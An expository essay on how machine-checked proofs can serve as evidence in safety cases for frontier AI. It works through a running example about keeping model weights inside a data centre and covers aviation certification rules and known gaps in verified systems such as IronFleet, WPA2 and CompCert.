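# Formal verification as evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

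## What a safety case is and what formal verification is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to show a regulator, and themselves, that they have the risk of a major accident under control. Formal verification, which comes from mathematics and computer science, means proving, usually with a computer check, that a model of a system meets a specification in every case covered. The two practices developed separately but are now being brought together for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because developers need good grounds for saying that a model, and the computers that hold it, will not cause a catastrophe.

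How much a mathematical proof strengthens a safety case depends on exactly what was proved and how that relates to the harm of concern, even though a proof looks like the strongest evidence possible.

### The parts of a safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, expects a safety case to connect claims to evidence through arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the case sets out to justify. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors published in June 2026, gives the example that reactor fuel will keep its radioactive products contained, both in normal running and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is whatever the operator offers in support, such as engineering calculations, test results, operating records or expert judgement. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim, for instance why tests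 on fresh fuel are relevant to fuel that has spent years in a reactor. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a full case looks like a tree, with the evidence at the bottom.

A case also needs a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. ONR wants the operator to state which facilities the case covers, for how long, on what assumptions, and where its boundaries lie. If the operator changes the plant, the argument may no longer apply.

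Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply this scheme to AI models in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They add an explicit objective that defines how much risk counts as "safe enough". In their example, a developer must show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. They also assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Good test results are therefore not enough without an argument for why they show the system is safe. A statement that the developer followed best practice is not enough either, because the case has to be about the outcome.

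Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, the year of the Act under which British nuclear sites are still licensed. Chemical plants faced a similar duty from 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough in England and a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. The first of the official inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The railway, defence, aerospace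 and self-driving car industries also adopted safety cases.

Writing a safety case can itself make a plant safer. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) describes an operator that found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves while preparing a case for a 1970s oil platform. The changes cost about £6 million. Most of the evidence for safety cases is anecdotal like this, though. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even if most practitioners think they do.

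### One small program, tested and proved

Suppose a data centre limits how much data may go out over its ordinary internet link to one billion bytes a day. Before each transfer a small program looks at two whole numbers: `sent`, the bytes that have already gone out today, and `request`, the bytes that somebody now wants to send. With `L` for the limit, a natural first version is:

```
if sent + request <= L then allow else refuse
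```

A specification is a precise statement of the property to be proved. Here it could be that, for every value of `sent` from 0 to `L` and every value of `request` that the machine can store, the program allows the request exactly when the true sum of the two numbers is at most `L`. The word "exactly" is needed because a program that refused every request would satisfy a specification that only prohibited allowing requests that take the total over `L`.

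The program has a bug that a tester's inputs miss. With 300 million bytes already sent, it correctly allows a request for 200 million more and refuses one for 800 million. It also gives the right answer for ten thousand other pairs of numbers picked at random. But the computer stores each number in 64 bits, so the largest it can hold is 2^64 − 1, about 18 quintillion, and a sum beyond that wraps round to zero and continues from there. With 300 million bytes sent, a request for 2^64 − 1 more produces a sum of 299,999,999. That is under the limit, so the program allows the request, and the sender can send far more data than the limit permits.

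Such requests are rare. For any value of `sent`, exactly `sent` of the 2^64 possible requests are bad, so a random choice hits one at most about once in 18 billion tries. A tester who tried the largest possible number would catch the fault at once, and good testers do think to try it. But testing depends on somebody thinking of the right input, and trying every pair of inputs is infeasible because the roughly 1.8 × 10^28 pairs would take about 585 billion years at a billion tests a second.

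The repair is to subtract instead of adding:

```
if request <= L - sent then allow else refuse
```

This version can be proved correct. Since `sent` is never more than `L`, the subtraction never drops below zero, so the machine computes `L - sent` correctly. Adding `sent` to both sides of `request <= L - sent` gives the specification, `sent + request <= L`, and subtracting `sent` reverses the step, so the two conditions are equivalent. The proof doesn't depend on the variables' particular values, so a few lines can cover all 1.8 × 10^28 cases. The same proof fails for the first version at the step that treats the machine's sum as the true sum, because nothing justifies that step.

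People also make mistakes in proofs, especially long ones. A proof checker can catch these mistakes. It is a small program, such as the kernel of Lean or Rocq (two systems for writing formal proofs), that accepts each step of a proof only if a fixed rule of logic permits it. Readers therefore don't have to trust the proof's author or even follow the proof. A checker can help a great deal with a proof like Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 129 pages and took months to verify. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a version that a computer can check.

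The checker confirms only that the theorem "follows from these definitions and axioms", as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) put it in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a company that sells verification. If an engineer had typed the daily limit with an extra zero, the checker would still have accepted the proof.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Some of the confusion arises because there are several methods of formal verification.

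In theorem proving, a person or an AI system writes a proof like the one above in a language that a checker can read. This method can prove the widest range of properties but has taken the most work. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code meet their specification for every input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two other landmarks, both from 2005: CompCert, a verified compiler (a compiler translates source code into machine instructions), and a checked proof of the four-colour theorem about colouring maps, which takes around 60,000 lines. Even experts find such proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

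In model checking, a software tool automatically explores every state that a finite description of the system can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the sequence of events that leads there. Engineers like model checking for protocols, where faults often appear only when messages arrive in a particular order. However, the number of states can grow too fast for the tool to finish.

Neural network verification proves properties of a trained network, usually that its outputs stay within limits for a defined set of inputs. A typical result is a proof that no change in brightness below a certain size will make an image classifier misread one particular photograph of a stop sign.

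### Frontier AI and its weights

The set of models considered frontier changes as developers release stronger ones, and laws define the category differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to "frontier models" as California's law defines them and to what the European Union's AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk.

A frontier model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training. The imaginary system in Buhl and colleagues' illustration has a trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill two terabytes and fit on a disk drive that anyone can buy. Although training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, copying one only requires copying files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

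Whoever wrote the program that enforces the daily limit decided what it should do, wrote a line of code to do it, and can point to the part of that line that enforces the limit. A model's behaviour instead comes from a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it scores better on examples and tasks. Engineers learn what they have made largely by running it, and nobody can point to the weights, among perhaps a trillion, that make it refuse to help with a weapon.

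This makes proof difficult. A specification has to be precise, and nobody has managed to write "harmful answer" as a formula over all possible text. The weights describe the network exactly, so in principle we can reason about them, but they lack the named parts and stated purposes that let an engineer break a proof about ordinary code into manageable pieces.

Safety cases for frontier AI systems are hard to write, with or without formal proof. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that these systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases are out of reach for now. But proofs about the software around a model, such as access controls, network gateways and the operating systems beneath them, can work much as they did for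 seL4, because people (or, increasingly, AI systems) write that software to a design.

Until recently, one could treat formal verification in safety cases for frontier AI as a research topic. Feakins and colleagues criticise most work on these safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model, whereas in older industries the case covers a plant from its first design until it is dismantled. Developers have begun to move in that direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts earn. Proofs have also become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)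 reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A developer who needs evidence quickly and can get proofs cheaply will be tempted to prove whatever is easiest and hope that it is relevant to the risk.

### The running example

The example claim from here on is that *the model's weights leave the data centre only through an approved transfer service*. The transfer service is a program allowed to send weights out, for example to another of the developer's sites, after checking who is requesting them and where they are going.

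The claim is either true or false, and it matters because stolen weights are very hard to get back. Much of it concerns ordinary software, where proof works best, but it also depends on the data centre's disks, cables and people with keys. A safety case for the claim would have to specify which model, building and kind of attacker it covers, and for how long. Its evidence would probably combine proofs about the code that controls the network, attempts by hired testers to smuggle data out, records of what happens to old disks, and someone's judgement about the staff.

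The program with the daily limit could be part of that safety case. At one billion bytes a day, two terabytes would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to leak over the ordinary link. A proof that the program never exceeds the limit is therefore useful, but it does not make the claim true, because the claim includes the word "only" and even a five-year leak would violate it. The proof also doesn't cover an employee who copies the weights to a disk and walks out of the building, since this involves no request to the program.

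## How a safety case joins proofs, tests and argument

The evidence for the transfer claim ranges from proofs about software to opinions about the staff, and the argument has to show how each item supports the claim. When the argument is written as prose in a document of several hundred pages, readers can easily miss an unjustified step. Many authors therefore draw it as a diagram, using one of two notations that emerged in the 1990s.

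### Two notations

In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, a goal is a statement the author wants to establish, a strategy is a way of breaking it into smaller goals, and a solution is an item of evidence. Context nodes fix the scope. An assumption is something the author takes as true without evidence, and a justification is a reason for choosing a particular strategy or goal. In the sample elements from *Safety Case Patterns*, a paper on reusing such diagrams, the strategy is to eliminate every hazard, and the context is the list of hazards that the engineers identified. One solution is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a hazard. The assumption is that the subsystems are independent, which would be false if, say, two of them shared a power supply.

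Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer elements than Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A claim in CAE corresponds to a goal in GSN, an argument to a strategy, and evidence to a solution. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence for AI systems, including formal methods, experiments, expert opinion and operating records.

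The *GSN Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules of GSN. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains it. Safety engineers devised both notations, but people increasingly use them for security too, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). Their use in security makes them suitable for the transfer claim, which is mostly about theft.

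### Assurance 2.0

Neither notation stops an author from drawing a neat diagram of a bad argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter method that has only five types of step:

- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, for instance by defining what it means for weights to "leave".
- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to another, such as from a program's source code to the compiled program.
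- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each route out of the building.
- Calculation works out one quantity from others. The 2,000 days that two terabytes would take to leak under the daily limit is an example.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a test report, proof or other item of evidence to a claim at the bottom of the tree.

A step is deductive if the claim must be true whenever its sub-claims are, and inductive if the sub-claims only make it likely. People who write safety cases often settle for inductive steps. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive ones wherever possible, because an inductive step leaves a gap, and a reader can't easily tell where it is or how much it matters.

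An author can often make a step deductive by adding a side claim, a condition under which the sub-claims establish the claim above. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim is that a test process is sound. The sub-claims are that the testers have a sound way of judging each outcome, that their procedure is sound and that they tested the actual software. These are enough only if nothing else could spoil the tests, so that condition becomes a side claim and needs its own evidence.

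A decomposition needs a complete list of parts, and the property has to carry over from the parts to the whole. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the claim is that no complete copy of the weights leaves the data centre, and the developer shows separately that no complete copy leaves over the network and none leaves on a disk. A thief could send half the weights over the network and carry out the other half on a disk, which would make the main claim false even though both sub-claims were true. The property does carry over if the claims are instead that no part of the weights leaves.

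Writing down a side claim such as "and nothing else matters" lets a reviewer ask for evidence for it. It doesn't make the conclusion more certain, and one could object that the change is cosmetic, since adding such a claim makes any argument deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the resulting argument as an approximation to a proof, with premises that are plausible rather than certain. For unfinished cases, they suggest a placeholder, "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

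*Assuring Transformative Technologies*, which describes software tools for Assurance 2.0, separates what the evidence measures from the useful claim inferred from it. Bloomfield and Rushby's example comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers use random tests to argue that a system is reliable. The measured claim should be that the system handled N demands in a row without failing and that no other failures occurred. Saying only that it "passed N tests" is too weak, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. Inferring reliability from this record is a separate step, which needs a side claim that the statistical model is valid, including the condition that the tests resemble real use.

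Good evidence should also be unlikely to turn up if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this with a measure from the philosophy of science. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

(P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)) / (P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false)).

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose hired testers spend two weeks trying to smuggle model weights out and fail. If there is no way out, they are certain to fail. If there is one, they might still have a 60% chance of missing it in so short a time, which gives a result of 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. With six months and the source code, their chance of missing it might fall to 10%, raising the result to 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and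 Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* treats numerical confidence as secondary to sound logic and a thorough search for objections.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a copy of the weights on a criminal's server. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, the testers may have attacked last year's version of the network.

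People who build a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the case to record the search for defeaters and the answer to each one. They also suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The safety case is good enough when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubts will always remain, but the developer must know about them and consciously accept them.

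Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model can't help with cyberattacks. They recommend bringing in outside challengers, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They would prioritize defeaters by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each defeater, with space for the claim it affects, the event that would trigger it, its reviewers and any remaining risk.

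### Where a proof fits

The useful claim is that the data centre never sends more than a billion bytes a day over its ordinary link. The evidence is a machine-checked proof about the program that enforces this limit, but the proof establishes only that a formal model of the program meets its specification.

To get from one to the other, the author must also show that the compiler translated the code correctly, that all traffic on the link goes through the program, that `L` has the right value and that `sent` is up to date. For example, suppose 900 million bytes have gone out and two requests for 100 million each arrive at the same moment. If the computer checks both requests before it updates `sent`, it will allow both, and the day's total will reach 1.1 billion. The proof is still correct, because each answer was right for the value of `sent` that the program received.

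The proof therefore makes one step deductive, from the program's code to its specification. The other steps need tests, inspection or judgement. The strength of the proof as evidence also depends on which error we are worried about. A sound checker would almost never accept a proof of a false theorem, so the proof is very strong evidence that the program's comparison is right. But the proof would be the same if a second cable bypassed the program, so it provides no evidence about whether such a cable exists.

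Authors can build arguments of this kind from a pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks to fill in. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, devised one for formal analysis. One branch leads to the verification results, and the other supports them with claims that the technique is trustworthy and that people applied it properly. The author also has to list any software that the analysis assumes is correct, along with its assumptions about the environment and the hardware.

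Basir, Denney and Fischer systematically derive a safety case from the proofs for computer-generated code. The proofs still provide the evidence, but the safety case highlights assumptions and outside dependencies that a reader might otherwise miss.

In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) recommends combining proof with other evidence in a case with several "legs", which are separate lines of argument for the same claim. A proof covers every input, but only for the code. Tests of the running system also exercise the compiler, hardware and settings together, though only on the inputs that somebody tries. A test under heavy load might well reveal the problem with simultaneous requests.

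### Aviation's rules for replacing tests with proof

Civil aviation has detailed rules about when a proof can replace a test. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the aircraft software standard DO-178C in December 2011. They released its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, at the same time, and developers can't use the supplement on its own. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with its regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

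DO-178C is a list of objectives, not a safety case. The objectives are more demanding for software whose failure would be more dangerous, but DO-178C doesn't spell out most of the argument for why meeting them makes the software safe. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, points out that DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, was about implementing requirements correctly. Safety requirements came from a separate process. A proof that software meets its requirements therefore can't show that those requirements would keep an aircraft safe.

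Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then detailed low-level requirements, source code and finally object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft. They have to check each stage against earlier ones. Under DO-178B, they normally tested object code to show that it met its requirements. Airbus did get credit for formal methods on the A380, but according to Joyce, persuading the authorities was apparently not easy.

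DO-333 allows formal analysis to replace many reviews and some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately, with proofs. An engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as conditions that must hold before and after it runs. A proof tool then tries to show that the C code satisfies them. Airbus used this method for parts of the critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. It took less effort than unit testing, partly because it made maintenance easier.

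Another manufacturer, Dassault-Aviation, experimented with proving that the flight control software of its business jets could handle abnormal inputs. Abstract interpretation, which analyses a program using ranges of values instead of individual ones, proved about 85% of the required properties. Theorem provers dealt with the rest. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and saved about as much on each software release.

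A developer who wants credit for a proof must also justify the method. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the conditions in a 2010 draft of the supplement. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.

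A software tool that the developer relies on generally needs qualification, a process for showing that the tool is dependable. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA commissioned a 2014–2016 study of whether qualifying them was feasible.

The formal model must also be conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the model is true of the real system. Joyce gives the example of a power controller with three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer leaves y out to simplify the model, and one version of the result implies that after z turns the power off, it stays off until x arrives. This is false of the real controller, because y can also turn the power on. A flawless proof about that model could therefore lead to a false conclusion about the controller. For the same reason, somebody has to review whether a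 formal specification captures the original ordinary-language requirement.

Testers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have run. If no test runs a particular line, they may have forgotten a test, or the line may do something that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so it can't provide this warning. DO-333 requires other checks in its place:

- The developer must prove each requirement in full and justify every assumption.
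- The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output may depend on an input that the design doesn't mention.
- Somebody must look for unreachable or unneeded code by review or another non-formal analysis.

Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods can't find every missing requirement. The DO-333 committee thought it practical to measure coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture. Joyce worried about the cost, fearing that developers who couldn't rule out unintended functions by proof would end up doing almost as much testing as before.

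Most of these proofs are about source code, but aircraft run object code, so the developer has to show that compiling preserves the proved properties. Airbus does this by analysing the compiler's output. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a way to verify the object code itself using a formal description of an ARM processor's instructions, though only as a proof of concept on a simple program.

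Formal proofs never replace all tests on the target hardware. Brown and colleagues expected testing to stay mandatory and to be the main way to verify object code. At Airbus, integration tests cover timing, hardware behaviour and the high-level requirements, which engineers write in ordinary language.

### An argument tree for the running example

We can now build a tree for the claim that the model's weights leave the data centre only through an approved transfer service. The claim's context is one model with a trillion weights, in one building, for one year. The attackers are a criminal group with help from at most one employee. The developer would need a separate claim to cover a thief who tricks the transfer service into sending the weights to the wrong place, since this claim would still be true.

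The first step, concretion, makes the claim more precise: *for one year, nothing from which an outsider could recover any part of the weights leaves the building, except in a transfer made by the service*. The next step, decomposition, splits this claim by route out of the building. All outgoing messages are supposed to pass through a gateway, which includes the daily-limit program.

- No weights leave over the network except through the service.
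  - Proof: the gateway's source code releases a message only if it carries the service's digital signature or is a customer reply within the daily limit.
  - Inspection: engineers who didn't write the specification have checked that it expresses this rule.
  - Test: the compiled gateway follows the rule on the data centre's own hardware, including under heavy load.
  - Inspection: every cable and radio link out of the building goes through the gateway.
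  - Judgement: only the service can produce its signature.
  - Test: hired attackers couldn't hide any weights in customer replies.
- No weights leave on an object that somebody carries out.
  - Test: disks taken from the servers are unreadable without keys that stay in the building.
  - Inspection: the keys are in the approved hardware, and nobody can export them.
  - Judgement: an employee acting alone can't copy readable weights onto another device.
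- Side claim: there are no other routes out.
  - Judgement: security specialists have looked for other routes and found none that would work.

Only one of the ten leaves is a proof. A developer could add more, such as proofs about the software that protects the signing key, but a proof can't rule out a hidden cable.

Several defeaters could undermine this tree. For example, an employee might connect a mobile modem to a server the day after the inspection. This possibility undercuts the evidence about cables and radio links, because the inspection covers only one day of the year that the claim covers. The developer could repeat the inspection at random times and install an alarm for new devices. This would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because the alarm might miss a modem used between inspections.

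An engineer might also update the gateway without redoing the proof, which would then apply to a program that is no longer running. The developer can answer this defeater more fully by having the hardware refuse to load any version except the one compiled from the proved code. This adds the claim that the hardware refuses other versions, which needs its own test.

If the hired attackers managed to hide a few weights in customer replies, that would be a more serious defeater. It would rebut the claim, which covers any part of the weights. The data centre has to send replies to serve customers, so the developer might fall back on the weaker claim that no usable copy of the model leaves within the year. At a billion bytes a day, the ordinary link could leak at most 365 billion bytes in that time, or about 18% of the model's two terabytes.

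But a thief could use a copy smaller than two terabytes. Developers often round weights to four bits each to save memory, usually with a modest loss of quality. A trillion weights would then take up only 500 billion bytes, and the year's leak would amount to 73% of a copy. The decomposition by route would also fail, because an employee could smuggle out the remaining 27%. The developer would instead have to add up the most that could leave by each route and compare the total with the size of the smallest usable copy. The proof of the daily limit helps to establish one number in that sum, the 365 billion bytes. The size of the smallest usable copy is a matter of judgement, and if somebody found a way to compress the model to 300 billion bytes, the weaker claim would fail too.

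## What a proof leaves unproved

The proof about the gateway supports the transfer claim only if its conclusion holds for the real system. That requires many things the proof does not cover, such as the compiler, to be correct. Together they make up the trusted base.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes four levels: the property that people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. There can be a gap between each level and the next. There are also smaller gaps between the implementation and the mathematical model that the proof is about, and between the source code and what the compiler and processor do with it.

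Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated where these gaps cause trouble in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of the same data on several servers and has to keep the copies consistent. The team read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a software tool duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. They found 16 bugs:

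- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

The researchers found 16 bugs in the three verified prototypes, but none were in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, although programmers often get these wrong and the team searched for such bugs specifically. A year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, and 16 bugs is a small sample. Even so, the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

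### From the intended property to the specification

People who send a request to a server usually expect it to take effect exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. If it took effect twice, a request to add one to a counter would add two. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the code no longer discarded duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they already knew this, and that their idea of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution. Both sides accepted the theorem, so a proof checker couldn't settle their disagreement.

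The other specification bug was in a sample program for Chapar. After reading a post that announced a new photo, the program should have checked that the photo was there. Instead it checked that the post wasn't empty, which was bound to be true.

Errors in specifications have long worried programmers. *Letter to the Editor* (1979), which draws on ten years of work on statistical software, distinguishes them from bugs in programs and reports that its writer could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful.

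If you break a program on purpose and its proof still passes, the specification may have a gap. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code. Depending on the function, it took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to expose the gap in IronFleet's specification. They also derived consequences from the specification itself and proved that it allowed a counter to reach any value after a single request, an unwanted behavior that showed the specification was incomplete.

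The same method works on the daily-limit program. If the developer deleted the code that adds each transfer to `sent`, the proof about the comparison would still pass, which would show that nobody had specified the running total. The developers of seL4 also run ordinary tests on verified code, partly to confirm that it does what they intended and not only what they specified. Such checks matter even more when an AI system writes the specification.

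### What the mathematical model leaves out

A model omits most details of the real system, and one of them may turn out to matter. This happened with WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi traffic in the 2010s. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. Researchers published proof sketches for this exchange in 2005, according to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020). *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) describes one proof that the key stayed secret and another that the encryption was secure. For more than a decade, nobody found an attack other than guessing the password.

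Vanhoef and a colleague, Frank Piessens, then found one, known as KRACK. The phone encrypts each message using the key and a counter, and a counter value must never repeat under the same key. The attack makes it repeat:

1. The phone receives the third handshake message, installs the key and sets the counter to zero.
2. The attacker, who sits between the phone and the router, blocks the phone's confirmation.
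3. The phone sends some encrypted data, and the counter goes up.
4. The router has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
5. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter to zero.

The next messages reuse old counter values. The key and counter together determine a stream of bits *k*, which the phone combines with a message *m* using XOR to get the encrypted text *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. If two messages use the same *k*, then *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, because the two copies of *k* cancel out. An attacker who can guess one message can therefore read the other.

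Both theorems were still true, because the attacker never learned the key and the encryption proof assumed that counter values didn't repeat. But nobody had proved that the handshake kept them from repeating.

Informal reasoning also failed to produce a reliable repair. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both the fixes they had first suggested and the one adopted by the standards body IEEE. Cremers and colleagues then spent about 12 person-months building the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes repeated messages and a power-saving mode that affects security even though it seems irrelevant. It also lets the attacker exploit a reused counter, whereas analyses with the same proof tool had traditionally assumed perfect encryption. The model exhibited the attacks when the fixes were left out, and the researchers could prove that the keys stayed secret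 when certain later fixes were included. A model that reproduces known attacks deserves more trust than one that doesn't, though it may still lack the detail that the next attack depends on.

The gateway's `sent` is also a counter, and might have the same weakness. Suppose the gateway keeps `sent` in memory and starts again from zero after a crash. A thief who can crash it gets another billion bytes each time, and could send out the full two terabytes with about 2,000 restarts. At one restart a minute, this would take a day and a half instead of five and a half years. The proof would still be correct, as with the simultaneous requests.

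Verdi had a similar bug. If a server couldn't open its saved data after a crash for any reason, even a temporary shortage of memory, it treated the data as nonexistent. It could then continue running without the results of earlier operations.

### From the source code to the compiled program

Many projects prove only that a design is correct, and programmers then write the code by hand. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, from Antithesis, a company that sells testing, describes bugs in several implementations of the Raft protocol, even though Raft has a formal specification.

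seL4 shows how much further a proof can reach. This operating system core, or kernel, controls which programs can use which memory and communicate with which others. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *seL4* a proof that connects an abstract specification to the kernel's C code. They defined what it means for a state of the C program to correspond to a state of the specification. They then proved that whenever the C program takes a step from a corresponding state, the specification allows a step to a state that corresponds to the new one. It follows that the kernel never does anything the specification rules out, however long it runs and whatever the programs on top of it do, provided that it starts in a corresponding state.

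The proof is about 200,000 lines long, including its libraries, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Anthropic puts the effort at 20 person-years.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler was correct. For some types of processor, an automatic tool now removes this assumption by checking that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Other proofs establish that the specification prevents one program from changing or obtaining another's data without permission. These proofs assume that the permissions are set up correctly.

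Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that the compiler is a serious source of doubt. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from most of the others, the compiler behind it probably had a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

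CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, was one of the 11 that Yang and colleagues tested. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Two more came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, which the next tool in the chain rejected. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle section after about six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the middle section of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of their reports.

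Proving properties of the compiled program directly avoids relying on a compiler. Keles points out that it also avoids having to model every programming language separately. But the models of the processor and the operating system remain in the trusted base, which Keles still considers huge.

### Hardware and surroundings

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust:

- **Unproved code.** The kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The developers check these by careful manual review.
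- **Working hardware.** Nobody has tampered with the processor, and it operates within its limits of temperature and so on. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory could violate this assumption.
- **Well-behaved devices.** Some devices, such as many network cards, read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The system's builder has to leave such devices out or verify the software that controls them.
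- **No hidden channels.** The proof of secrecy covers only the ways of leaking information that the model includes. The developers know that it leaves out timing.

The list also includes a weaker part of the proof. Virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data, can affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved the conditions they thought were needed to rule out problems, but the proof checker couldn't check whether they had missed one.

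Whether a gap matters depends on the claim. If a proof doesn't cover timing, a malicious program could leak data by answering quickly to signal a 0 and slowly to signal a 1. At one bit in each of a million customer replies a day, sending two terabytes would take about 44,000 years, so the gap is negligible for the claim about the network link. But sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 22 seconds, and a thief with that key might be able to read a stolen disk, so the gap is serious for the claim about disks.

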